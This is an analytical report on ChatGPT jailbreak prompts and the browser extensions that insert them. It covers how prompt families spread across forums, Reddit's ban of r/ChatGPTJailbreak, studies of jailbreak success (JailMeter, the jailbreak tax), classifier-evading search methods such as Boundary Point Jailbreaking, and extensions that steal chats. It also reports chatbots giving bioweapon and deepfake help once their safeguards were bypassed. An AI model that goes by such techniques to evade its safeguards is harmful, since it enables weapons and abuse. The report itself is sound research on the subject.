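The simplest tools store a user's own prompts and put one into the text box on request. The Chrome store suggests several of these on its page for the larger extension AIPRM, including AI Prompt Genius, for building a personal library of prompts, and Superpower ChatGPT, which adds folders, search and chains of prompts. Neither is advertised there as a jailbreak tool, but a user can save a jailbreak prompt in either one like any other prompt.

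AIPRM offers a shared library of prompts. Its store page, last updated on 30 March 2026, advertises more than 4,500, chiefly for marketing, sales and getting web pages to rank well in search engines. The store lists 1,000,000 users, while AIPRM claims over 2 million in its own description. Google told Hsu and colleagues that the store counts copies of Chrome that have the extension installed and have contacted its update servers in the past seven days. AIPRM's figure could instead include everyone who ever signed up.

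AIPRM is the only extension of this kind whose jailbreak prompts have been counted. Shen and colleagues collected 3,930 prompts that its staff and users shared between January and June 2023, and classified 25 (0.6%) as jailbreak prompts. These came from 23 of the 2,777 accounts that had contributed prompts. On FlowGPT, a website for sharing prompts, 4.6% of prompts were jailbreak prompts.

The researchers relied on users' own tags to identify jailbreak prompts on FlowGPT, but on AIPRM they searched for the word "jailbreak" in each prompt's title, description or text. That search would have missed a DAN prompt that never used the word, and it could have caught a harmless prompt that did. Even if it found only one in ten, jailbreak prompts would have made up only 6% of the library. This is good evidence that AIPRM's prompts were overwhelmingly for ordinary work, at least in early 2023. It is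 weaker evidence about use, because a few popular prompts can account for much of the activity on a site, and Shen and colleagues didn't count how often people ran each one.

Other extensions and scripts hide some of the vendor's moderation notices from the user. In the Chrome Web Store, one maker first promises to stop the moderation filter from flagging or blocking text, then writes two sentences later, "The extension only hides the moderations prompts, OpenAI still flags the messages." Only the second statement fits how the safeguards work. Such a tool doesn't make ChatGPT answer anything it would otherwise refuse, and hiding the warnings makes it harder for users to notice that their account is in trouble.

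### Why the tools break

An extension that fills in a chatbot's text box first has to find it. Each element on a page has a type and a position in the page's structure, and many also have an identifier or class names, which the site's developers use for styling. The extension's developer uses some of these details to describe the text box in code, in what programmers call a selector or locator. The vendor's developers can change the same details without notice whenever they rebuild the page. If they do, the extension can't find the text box, even though a user still sees it in the same place.

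Software testers have long had the same difficulty with scripts that click through a website to check that it works. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that reuse recorded procedures on websites, summarises earlier research finding that such scripts break mostly because locators and page structure have changed, and less often because the site has dropped a function. This can happen quickly. *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications* (2025) gives the example of a site redesigned between September 2022 and January 2023. The redesign moved buttons and links, which probably broke any test script written for the older version.

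Changes to ChatGPT's site have also broken extensions. On 1 May 2024, users of one ordinary ChatGPT extension reported on the code-sharing site GitHub that it had stopped working. Its developer fixed the code, but users had to wait for the store to review the new version. The repaired extension worked for a couple of days. Then OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a new web address, and a user reported trouble again. Chrome and Firefox let extensions act only on sites they have permission to access, so a change of address can disable an extension even if the page looks the same.

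The maker of a different add-on, for Firefox, released a version on 10 May that asked for access to the new address. The version notes on Mozilla's add-on site also list a fix for an earlier release that had broken the ChatGPT page. Users often can't tell whether ChatGPT or the extension is at fault. A reviewer in the Chrome Web Store wrote on 3 May that a tool had stopped working that day and guessed that a ChatGPT update was the reason, but admitted to not knowing.

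None of these was a jailbreak tool, but an extension that inserts jailbreak prompts relies on the same text box at the same address, so the same changes could have affected it.

According to Google, Chrome clears userscripts when the extension that runs them updates, so the developer has to write code to restore them. Google's newer rules for extensions removed some functions, and Hsu and colleagues note that developers sometimes had no alternative. Extensions can also interfere with each other, and AIPRM asks its users to uninstall other ChatGPT extensions so that it works reliably.

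### Attempts at self-repair

The easiest way to protect a script against page changes is to describe each element in several ways. *ChatGPT converts pasted text to file attachment*, a post on OpenAI's forum, includes a harmless userscript that stops ChatGPT from turning long pasted texts into attachments. The script tries several descriptions of the text box so that it can "survive minor DOM changes", which works as long as one of them still fits.

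*LLM-for-X* goes further by trying to recover when a chatbot's page changes. The extension looks for an element that resembles the one it lost, such as one with the same identifier, some of the same class names or the same position in the page's element tree. If that fails, it reports a problem and lets the user point to the text box and the answer with the mouse, then remembers the choice. Teufelberger and colleagues tested the tool with 14 people, but they measured how quickly and easily participants completed writing, reading and coding tasks, not how often the recovery works.

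The most ambitious repair system comes from social media research. In *Social-Annotate*, Najafi, Uluturk and Varol (2026) built an extension that adds survey questions to posts on 12 platforms, so people can label the posts where they normally see them. They call its reliance on page structure a "brittle dependency" and worry most that the extension can fail without an error message. If it can't find the posts, the questions don't appear, and the researchers may notice only when they find a gap in their data.

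Their solution is to have a language model, such as Claude or Gemini, write new selectors. A program gives the model a shortened copy of the page's code and a list of the elements the extension needs. The program checks the model's selectors against the saved page and sends any errors back to the model for another try. It then opens the page in a real browser, fills in a test survey and checks that the extension recorded the right details of the post. A person has to approve the new selectors before they go into use.

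Najafi and colleagues could not test against future redesigns, so they used old copies of pages from the Internet Archive where they could and current pages elsewhere. They did not give the model any existing selectors.

| Site | Pages used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X (formerly Twitter) | Archived pages from 2010, 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2026 | Surveys worked on all five; the program couldn't get the time of posting from the 2010 page |
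| Bluesky | Archived pages from 2023 and 2026 | Both worked |
| Reddit, Mastodon, WhatsApp, Telegram, Truth Social | Saved copies of current pages | Surveys appeared on all of them |
| LinkedIn | Saved copy of the current page | Not evaluated, because the page was too long for the model |
| Instagram | None | Not evaluated, because some elements appear only after a click |

The X results are impressive, given how much the site changed in 16 years, but they come from a handful of static saved pages. A chatbot's page adds elements as the answer arrives, so it is probably more like Instagram than like an archived X page. *LLM-for-X* has to check the page for new text at short intervals, and it treats an answer as complete only when the text has stopped changing for a set time.

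Better repair would help a jailbreak extension find the text box again, but it wouldn't make the prompt more effective. In software testing, the site can usually still perform the intended action once the script finds the right button. A jailbreak extension could insert its prompt correctly and still get a refusal, because the vendor may have patched the behaviour the user wants.

### An extension that stopped in July 2023

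An extension called ChatGPT Workaround tried to solve that problem by keeping its users supplied with prompts that still worked. ChromeBoard's copy of its store listing, *ChatGPT Workaround*, shows more than 2,000 users. That is far fewer than AIPRM has, but about 82% of the extensions that Hsu and colleagues examined had fewer than 1,000.

The extension's maker offered to save users the long search through forums for the latest jailbreak, warning that there was a good chance the prompt they found "might already be patched". But the listing dates the last version to 12 July 2023, and the only change advertised for that version was the removal of ads. Unless the maker had another way of refreshing the prompts, anyone who installed the extension later got old prompts that OpenAI had had time to patch.

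The maker may also have been able to change the prompts without publishing a new version, because an extension can fetch text from a website. The listing doesn't show whether this one did. Even then, someone would have had to keep finding new prompts, and the extension would still have depended on a page that OpenAI kept changing.

This kind of neglect is common in the Chrome store. Of the roughly 124,000 extensions there in February 2023, 59.5% had never received an update. Only about 60% of the extensions added in 2021 were still there a year later. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that some extensions are finished when they first appear and need no updates, but a tool that depends on both the layout of ChatGPT's page and a supply of working jailbreaks can't go without them for long.

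AIPRM released a new version on 2 March 2026, according to its store listing, and another by the end of that month. It sells paid features, so its developer has a reason to keep updating the extension. Extensions that had received updates averaged 30,708 users, compared with 1,974 for those that had never been updated. Popularity may encourage developers to maintain an extension, or maintenance may attract users, and the averages don't show which.

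No systematic study appears to have measured how often jailbreak extensions and userscripts succeed. Large studies of AI-themed extensions have looked at other questions, such as malware. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) identified 154 malicious extensions among 5,551 launched between January and mid-September 2025. User numbers and star ratings are poor evidence of success, since people can install a tool that doesn't work or like one for its other features.

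If a tool only inserts prompts, the best available evidence of how well it works is the success rate of the prompts themselves. The tool can't be expected to do better than pasting the same text by hand the same number of times, and it will do worse whenever it fails to find the text box. A tool that hides notices has no attack success rate to measure, because it doesn't change the model's answer.

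## How prompts and tools spread

Many of the jailbreak prompts that people paste in by hand or insert with a browser tool come from online posts, which others copy, test and reword. Shen and colleagues followed this process from December 2022 to December 2023.

### From forums to websites

Shen and colleagues looked for prompts in Reddit's public forums, in Discord chat servers, which people join through an invite link, and on websites that collect prompts. They found similar numbers of jailbreak prompts in all three over the year.

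| Source | Jailbreak prompts | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, three forums | 425 | December 2022 to November 2023 |
| Discord, six servers | 469 | December 2022 to December 2023 |
| FlowGPT | 405 | December 2022 to December 2023 |
| JailbreakChat | 79 | February to May 2023 |
| AIPRM | 25 | January to June 2023 |
| Two published datasets | 2 | Not given |

A family of similar prompts usually started on Reddit or Discord, as DAN did. It tended to reach prompt websites last, on average 23 days after it first appeared on either platform. A vendor that watched both platforms could therefore have seen a typical family about three weeks before it reached the websites.

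Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord together supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreak prompts, but from September websites supplied more than 75%. Some families began to appear on websites without first circulating on a forum, and two of the 11 largest, "Exception" and "Narrative", appeared only on FlowGPT.

The 75% figure comes from a single website, FlowGPT, because the AIPRM prompts end in June and the JailbreakChat prompts in May, leaving no other website in the data from September. The researchers also accepted every FlowGPT prompt that its author had tagged as a jailbreak, whereas on Reddit they extracted prompts that followed a standard layout. If Reddit users had stopped using that layout, their share would have fallen even if they were posting as much as before. FlowGPT's rise looks real, but it doesn't show that people had lost interest in forums. The forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak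 had 13,500 accounts when Shen and colleagues described it, and it kept growing for another two years.

Shen and colleagues saw users begin to package jailbreak prompts with a language model and offer the two as a service, which FlowGPT made possible and a forum post did not. Reddit and Discord became places to advertise these services. FlowGPT uploaders had to choose a model for each prompt, and they chose the older GPT-3.5 for 90% of the jailbreak prompts and GPT-4 for less than 3%.

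Criminals packaged jailbreaks in a similar way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-criminals “Jailbreak” AI Chatbots For Malicious Ends* describes research by the security company SlashNext into tools advertised as custom language models for crime. Most of them, except one called WormGPT, seemed only to connect to jailbroken versions of public chatbots. A buyer of such a tool may never see the prompt it depends on, and can't easily tell whether the chatbot's vendor has patched it.

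### Votes and copies

JailbreakChat was an early attempt to sort good prompts from bad ones. Its maker, Alex Albert, collected prompts from Reddit and other forums and added some of his own. Visitors could also submit prompts, which appeared on the site after a brief check. Logged-in users voted each prompt up or down depending on whether it worked for them, and the site ranked prompts by upvotes minus downvotes. By April 2023, Albert also had a newsletter with several thousand followers, according to Fortune (2023).

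*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of how to detect jailbreaks as they change, treats this net score as a signal of a prompt's cumulative success, since users could change their votes at any time. The score is less useful to someone who wants a prompt that works today. A prompt that collected hundreds of upvotes in March keeps them after a patch in May unless voters come back to change their votes, and people who have moved on have little reason to do so.

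*JailbreaksOverTime* gives 2024 as the year the site stopped, while Shen and colleagues report no updates after May 2023. Both could be right if the site stayed online and open to votes after it stopped adding prompts. In that case, later visitors would have been choosing from a list of old prompts.

Copies also end up in research datasets. The 2025 survey of prompt security *SoK* introduced one with 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, over 300 times as many as Shen and colleagues found. Some of the sources are attack methods that researchers built, and a program can produce thousands of prompts from one method, so the total doesn't measure how much people share. Such datasets preserve prompts after the original posts disappear, and both vendors and attackers can download them.

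### Who posts

Of the 7,308 accounts that shared prompts of any kind in Shen and colleagues' data, 803 shared at least one jailbreak prompt, and 632 of those did so only once. The researchers concluded that sharing jailbreaks was mainly an amateur activity and that nobody could guarantee how well the prompts worked. Comments under a post often discussed whether its prompt worked, so readers were in effect doing the testing.

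Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts that kept refining and sharing jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. That comes to about 250 prompts, or roughly 18% of the collection, from 3.5% of the accounts. The most prolific user posted 36 jailbreak prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days, joined in discussions of strategy, and quickly adapted GPT-3.5 prompts for GPT-4 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Steady contributors may account for an even larger share, since one person can use different names on Reddit and Discord.

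Many more people use jailbreak prompts than post them. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed chatbot users and found that three reasons for jailbreaking were about equally common: exploring the chatbot's limits (14.2% of participants), entertainment (13.4%) and getting information it had refused to give (13.2%). Those who had tried jailbreaking were slightly more likely to be men and to be young, and they rated their own knowledge of chatbots higher. Jailbreaking was more common among people who had started using chatbots very recently or very long ago than among those in between. The newcomers probably rely most on copied prompts, although these results don't test that.

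Most families of prompts did not spread far. Those with fewer than nine prompts averaged two accounts and two places, while larger families averaged 24 accounts and seven places. Shen and colleagues suggest that people share a prompt once it proves effective, which leads to more variants. But part of the difference arises because a family with more prompts has more chances to include another account or site. Shen and colleagues mainly tested prompts from the 11 largest families, so it is hard to tell whether the small ones failed to spread because they didn't work or because few people saw them.

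### Reach and secrecy

When someone posts a prompt publicly, more people can test and reword it, but the vendor's staff can read it too. Some people therefore try to keep their prompts within a smaller group.

The clearest example is the "Anarchy" family, whose prompts encourage amoral answers. It began on Discord and took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the accompanying comments, Shen and colleagues found people asking others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. The family's first recorded prompt dates from 3 April 2023, so it reached Reddit around 23 August, about 17 days before its last recorded prompt on 9 September.

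Whether the secrecy worked is less clear. "Anarchy" is one family, and Shen and colleagues had no comparable family without requests for secrecy, so the delay could have had other causes. They also did not establish when OpenAI noticed the prompts. Their other evidence that people value privacy is weak. Discord accounts that posted jailbreak prompts shared an average of 2.56 of them, compared with 2.21 for ordinary prompts.

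The most secretive groups are probably missing from the data. To find Discord servers, the researchers searched a public directory for "ChatGPT" and inspected the 20 with the most members, so they would have missed groups that avoid directories or stay small. Some jailbreakers may not post anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, which nobody could discover by searching Reddit.

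Outsiders who get into a Discord server can still have trouble following the discussion. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026) studied Discord chats about cybercrime, where several conversations run through the same channel at once and members use expressions that newcomers don't know. Jailbreak groups may well be similar, but their jargon can obscure only the discussion. The prompt itself has to be text that a chatbot understands, so a vendor that gets a copy can test it.

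### Reddit bans its largest jailbreak forum

By December 2025, r/ChatGPTJailbreak had more than 229,000 users, about 17 times the number Shen and colleagues reported. Reddit banned it on 18 December. The technology news site PiunikaWeb reported that the ban surprised members and cited a user on X who said they had received no warning.

Reddit's notice to visitors cited Rule 8 of its content policy, which prohibits breaking the site or interfering with its normal use. The rule is an odd fit for a forum that shared prompts for other companies' chatbots. Some users guessed that Reddit wanted to protect its deals to supply data to companies such as OpenAI, but PiunikaWeb presents this only as speculation.

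*Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) summarises a WIRED report that Reddit users had been exchanging ways to make Google's and OpenAI's chatbots undress women in photographs. In a thread about Gemini, one user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and another replied with a fake image of her in one. Reddit removed the request and the image after WIRED alerted it.

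A Reddit spokesperson told WIRED that site rules prohibited intimate images made without consent, and that Reddit had banned the forum where the discussion took place. Mwende doesn't name the forum, but Shopifreaks' *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (2025), a short item in an e-commerce newsletter, names r/ChatGPTJailbreak as one place where users had traded such tips. Image abuse is therefore a likely reason for the ban, and a more plausible one than interference with the site. But the public notice cited a different rule, and Reddit doesn't appear to have explained the difference. It is also unclear whether WIRED's questions prompted the ban or came after it.

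The forum may not have been essential to the abuse, since a jailbreak prompt adds little when a plain request works. In limited tests, WIRED found that basic requests in English could turn photos of clothed women into bikini deepfakes. OpenAI told WIRED that it had relaxed some restrictions on showing adult bodies in nonsexual situations earlier that year, but that it still prohibited altering someone's likeness without consent and banned accounts for explicit deepfakes.

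PiunikaWeb reported that Discord servers were filling up with former members and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, but it gave no numbers. One of these platforms may be a forum whose operators call themselves the ChatGPTJailbreak community. It runs on Lemmy, software that lets anyone host a Reddit-like site on their own server, and its users discuss prompts for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. URLert, a service that assesses websites, describes the forum's traffic as low and lists it at about 1.8 million in a popularity ranking. Most of the 229,000 have evidently not become regular visitors there. Some will have gone to Discord and others to the remaining Reddit forums. Many had probably stopped reading long before the ban, since people can remain members of a Reddit forum without visiting it.

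*It Takes a Forum* (2026) studied other communities, on Reddit and the anonymous message board 4chan, where people make abusive sexual images of real women. Most of the material on Reddit came from people promoting commercial "nudifying" apps. On 4chan, members openly discussed jailbroken general-purpose models and models that anyone can download, and the most active participants made images or taught others how to. When the 4chan thread reaches the site's post limit and closes, members continue in a new one.

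Techniques can move between chatbots as well as between forums. In July 2026, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reported that a prompt that had made ChatGPT produce graphic sexual and violent images also worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot. Researchers at the security company Mindgard found that the prompt never explicitly asked for such images.

### X changes its terms

The Reddit ban coincided with new terms of service at X, the social network that hosts Grok. PiunikaWeb reported that the terms would forbid "jailbreaking", "prompt engineering" and "prompt injection" meant to override safety controls, and that violators could lose their accounts. It credited the discovery to a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator.

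X's own summary, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), is consistent with PiunikaWeb's report but doesn't mention jailbreaking. It announces "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services" from 15 January 2026, and makes users responsible for their prompts and for what the AI produces. Judging by the reported wording, the clause covers attempts to override safety controls, such as jailbreaking Grok, but it is less clear that it would stop someone from posting a prompt for Claude.

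PiunikaWeb wrote that the two events, together with unspecified removals of material from GitHub, looked like a coordinated effort by the large platforms, but the only evidence it offers is the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that many jailbreakers still chose to post their findings on X.

### Individuals with an audience

A well-known jailbreaker can spread news of a jailbreak much faster than an anonymous forum account. In June 2026, the jailbreaker Pliny claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Anthropic disputed the claim, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, which distinguishes getting a model past a refusal in conversation from defeating the safety classifiers. A real screenshot of an alarming answer doesn't necessarily show that the classifiers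 failed.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. 0DIN, a platform that pays people to find jailbreaks, called Pliny's viral post the immediate cause. But Anthropic said the government had described only a possible narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws (quoted in Willison, 2026). Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had shown the government's report, also described the technique as a request to "fix this code" and thought the model had worked as intended.

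Moussouris had read the report, so the code request is the better-supported explanation. The post may still have made officials more anxious, but 0DIN's account doesn't establish that the post led to the order.

A viral post reveals little about the supply of jailbreaks. According to 0DIN's own records, it already held 11 that worked on Fable 5 when Pliny's jailbreak was making headlines, and the shutdown had cut its testing short. It had counted 91 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. 0DIN deals in jailbreaks, so it has an interest in showing that they are plentiful, although the falling numbers also favour Anthropic.

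In July 2026 a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have a method that worked on all the major models, but withheld the details to allow for disclosure, so outsiders can't test the claim. It has some support from research that Barton-Cooper and Gleave refer to, conducted by one of them, which combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. But a single method that worked on every major model would be a considerably stronger result.

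Withholding details keeps a dangerous method from people who would misuse it, but it also gives the author publicity without the scrutiny that a forum post gets. Barton-Cooper and Gleave blame part of the problem on the vendors. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and similar weapons, but participants must sign secrecy agreements that can bar them from publishing even after a fix. Most other vendors exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, evidence that a universal jailbreak had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

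Barton-Cooper and Gleave both work on AI safety and would benefit from better reporting channels, but the restrictions they quote come from the vendors' own programme rules. They prefer Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a secrecy agreement. They can also tell other vendors about it, and can publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

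## What users get, and what they risk

People who try a shared jailbreak prompt usually judge it by whether the chatbot agrees to answer. The answer may still be vague, off topic or wrong, and users can lose their privacy or their account in the process.

### Agreeing and delivering

Researchers, too, have often judged jailbreaks leniently. Tests of GCG, an automated attack, checked replies for typical refusal phrases to decide whether the model had refused. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard, counting a jailbreak as successful only if the chatbot understood what the user wanted and answered completely, as it would answer a harmless request.

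Jailbreaks make this hard to judge because they fill replies with extra material, such as disclaimers or computer code. JailMeter strips this out before reaching a verdict. One AI model splits the reply into pieces by meaning, and a second selects the pieces that bear on the original question. Two more models grade the selection between 0 and 1, one for relevance (how well it answers the question) and the other for conciseness (how little padding it contains). The two grades combine into a single score:

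quality = relevance − *β* × (1 − conciseness)

The number *β* sets the penalty for padding, and Huang and colleagues recommend 0.5. A selection with a relevance of 0.9 and a conciseness of 0.6 therefore scores 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The second model uses the graders' comments to improve its selection until the score stops rising or it reaches the round limit. A final model compares the selected pieces with the question and decides whether the jailbreak succeeded.

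To test this, the researchers wrote 60 harmful questions, applied 11 jailbreak methods to each, and sent the 660 prompts to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They discarded replies that contained refusal phrases and labelled 330 of the rest by hand. Their published scores imply that only 73 of those 330 replies (22%) completely answered the question.

They also ran other researchers' judges on the same replies, including those from the jailbreak benchmarks StrongREJECT and JailbreakRadar.

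| Judge | Verdicts that matched the human label | Complete answers it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| JailMeter | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| JailMeter, small version | 95.2% | 90.4% |
| StrongREJECT | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| The judge from Shen and colleagues | 70.6% | 0% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29.1% | 98.6% |

A judge that called every reply a failure would have matched the human label 78% of the time, so the last column is as important as the first. StrongREJECT was too strict, while JailbreakRadar accepted almost anything that sounded cooperative. The judge from Shen and colleagues missed every complete answer and accepted some incomplete ones. That makes their success rates, such as the 0.685 for GPT-3.5, less certain, but they could be either too high or too low. Huang and colleagues ran this judge on GPT-4o mini, and their test left out plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

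The full JailMeter needs about ten model calls per reply, so Huang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate it in a single call. They used the small model to score the 11 methods again on 12 Llama and GPT models. Some methods succeeded far less often than their inventors had reported. These methods typically reword the harmful question, split it up or rewrite it repeatedly, which can change its meaning. The chatbot then answers a different question, and a lenient judge counts that as a success.

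JailMeter may be less accurate on chatbots other than GPT-4o mini, which produced all the labelled replies. JailMeter also did best when it ran on GPT-4o mini, and its accuracy fell to 91.2% when it ran on the larger GPT-4o. For attacks over several turns, the labels covered only the last reply, so someone who gathered a full answer piece by piece could count as having failed.

A jailbreak prompt can even make a chatbot refuse a request it would otherwise fulfill. GPT-3.5, for example, stayed in character and declined to write campaign emails that it wrote when asked plainly.

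### The jailbreak tax

A complete answer can still be wrong, and JailMeter doesn't check facts. Checking them would require questions with known answers and a version of the model that doesn't refuse, to show how accurately the model could have answered. Researchers rarely have either for questions about weapons.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions. They used 1,000 school maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and a set of harder maths problems. They instructed or retrained Meta's Llama models to refuse these subjects, then applied eight kinds of jailbreak. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded the maths problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking, so that its safety training made it refuse. As a baseline, they used the same problems reworded to involve unicorns and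 magic potions.

They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

jailbreak tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*

Here *B* is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and *J* is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school problems. PAIR, a method in which another AI model keeps rewording the request until the target complies, had the worst tax, as high as 91%. That would leave about 8% of the answers correct.

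Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. The model stayed largely accurate after seeing many examples of an assistant answering forbidden questions, so refusal training had not made it worse at maths. A high success rate did not predict accurate answers either. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related method got answers more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaks cut accuracy by up to 26%.

Wrong answers can look convincing. In one problem about smuggled cargo, the jailbroken model explained its working in detail and reached 7 kilograms, when the correct answer was 20. A user who didn't already know the answer might not notice the mistake.

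Stronger models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. The Anthropic study *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to several Claude models and tested the models on five sets of harmless science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when set to reason for as long as possible. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the request with a code or cipher, and the stronger models could decode some that Haiku couldn't. Jailbreaks based on role-play or fake instructions reduced the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 and later models by less than 10%.

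Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement across three sizes of Llama. The choice of attacks may explain the difference. Rewording can remove necessary information that even a more capable model can't recover, whereas decoding improves with capability. Zhu and colleagues also asked each question in ten different ways and kept the best result for each jailbreak. This is a reasonable model of a determined attacker, but it probably understates what a casual user loses.

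The loss in accuracy also depends on the type of question. The Claude models lost 12.0% of their accuracy on the question set that relied most on recall and 21.8% on the set that required the most reasoning. In an early test where the model carried out a longer task by itself, the average loss was 40%, even for a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals.

The safeguards are therefore likely to be the main obstacle for someone who pastes a persona prompt into a strong current chatbot. If the prompt gets past them, the answer may be nearly as good as the model can give. Most of the 28 jailbreaks could not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Some elaborate ciphers did so 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

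The exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which uses an automated search to find text that misleads the classifiers. It evaded them on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts and reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. This search takes more skill and effort than copying a forum post. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less accurate when they argue that it is safe.

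### Extensions that copy conversations

An extension that inserts prompts into a chatbot's page needs access to that page, and the same access lets it copy any conversation the user opens there. Since 2025, security researchers have documented extensions that copied conversations from millions of people.

The largest case involves Urban VPN Proxy, a free privacy tool with more than 6 million Chrome users. Koi, which sells software for detecting harmful extensions, found that an update on 9 July 2025 had added code to capture prompts and answers on ten AI platforms, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Existing users got the code automatically and could stop the collection only by uninstalling the extension. Koi found the same code in seven other listings from the publisher, with over 8 million users in total across Chrome and Microsoft's Edge browser. Koi has a commercial interest in alarming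 findings, but the publisher confirms the collection in its privacy policy and says it discloses prompts for "marketing analytics purposes".

Other extensions posed as AI tools. The Hacker News' *Two Chrome Extensions Caught Stealing ChatGPT and DeepSeek Chats from 900,000 Users* (2026) describes two that asked permission to collect anonymous data but sent complete conversations to the attackers' servers every 30 minutes. According to OX Security's *900K Users Compromised*, the attackers copied a legitimate AI sidebar, so the extensions worked as users expected. Microsoft detected activity from the extensions at more than 20,000 organisations, which suggests that many people installed them on work computers.

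The closest case to a jailbreak tool is a group of 16 browser extensions that the security company LayerX reported in January 2026. Their makers advertised them as "ChatGPT mods", according to SC Media's *Researchers find 16 browser extensions stealing ChatGPT session tokens*. The extensions stole the session token, a code that the browser sends to OpenAI to prove that the user has logged in. Anyone with the token can access the account, according to LayerX's *How We Discovered A Campaign of 16 Malicious Extensions*, so the risk extends beyond the conversation on the screen.

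In July 2026, 24 Канал's *Шпион в браузере* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, also described a tool for improving prompts, Prompt Optimizer – SecondBrain, which had about 100,000 users and took their conversations on nine AI platforms. Cyber Security News' *PromptSnatcher Ad Blocker Extensions Steal AI Chats From ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) reports on two ad blockers with about 90,000 users that recorded chats on eight platforms. Both did block ads, so a tool that works as advertised may still be copying conversations.

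Some well-known companies collect chats more openly. The analytics company Similarweb added chat collection to its extension in May 2025 and has notified users with a pop-up since January 2026, according to The Hacker News. Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, describes how a malicious extension could go beyond reading chats and manipulate the AI assistants built into Chrome, Edge and other browsers.

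Most extensions are not malicious. In the 2025 study of AI-themed extensions, researchers identified just under 3% as malicious. There seems to be no comparable figure for jailbreak tools. People who use these tools may have more to lose than most extension users, because their chats can include questions that a chatbot refused and that they would least want linked to their name. Pasting a prompt by hand avoids the risk of a malicious extension.

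### Losing the account

OpenAI's terms of use forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", so jailbreaking ChatGPT breaks the terms even if the answer is harmless. Under OpenAI's *Usage Policies*, people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access. The terms also forbid extracting output automatically, which could apply to some browser tools that copy answers, even ones unrelated to jailbreaks.

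The best-known recent bans concern biological weapons. On 25 July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since OpenAI upgraded it the previous summer, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Some got step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high school biology students could follow. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report the incidents to the authorities, which US law doesn't require it to do.

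Summaries of the investigation don't include the number of these people who used a jailbreak. Some may have asked without one, in which case OpenAI banned them for the subject of their questions. ChatGPT answered some of the questions before OpenAI closed the accounts, so getting an answer doesn't mean the account is safe.

Anthropic has also blocked users after linking their use of Claude to possible bioweapons research, the political blog Legal Insurrection reported in September 2026 (Eastman (2026), in *Anthropic Blocks Users After Claude Is Linked to Potential Bioweapons Research*). Few users who appeal to Anthropic get their accounts back.

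### Why people do it

In the 2025 survey of chatbot users, about equal numbers said they had jailbroken a chatbot to explore its limits, for entertainment or to get information it had refused to give. Most people who jailbreak a chatbot probably don't want a weapon, but people may hide harmful motives in a survey, and the last answer could cover anything from medical advice to a recipe for poison.

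Fiction is another plausible motive, since a novelist or someone playing a role-playing game may want a villain who stays in character. The evidence is indirect. Jailbreak prompts tend to resemble ordinary prompts about games and stories, but that could also be because stories are a convenient disguise for other requests.

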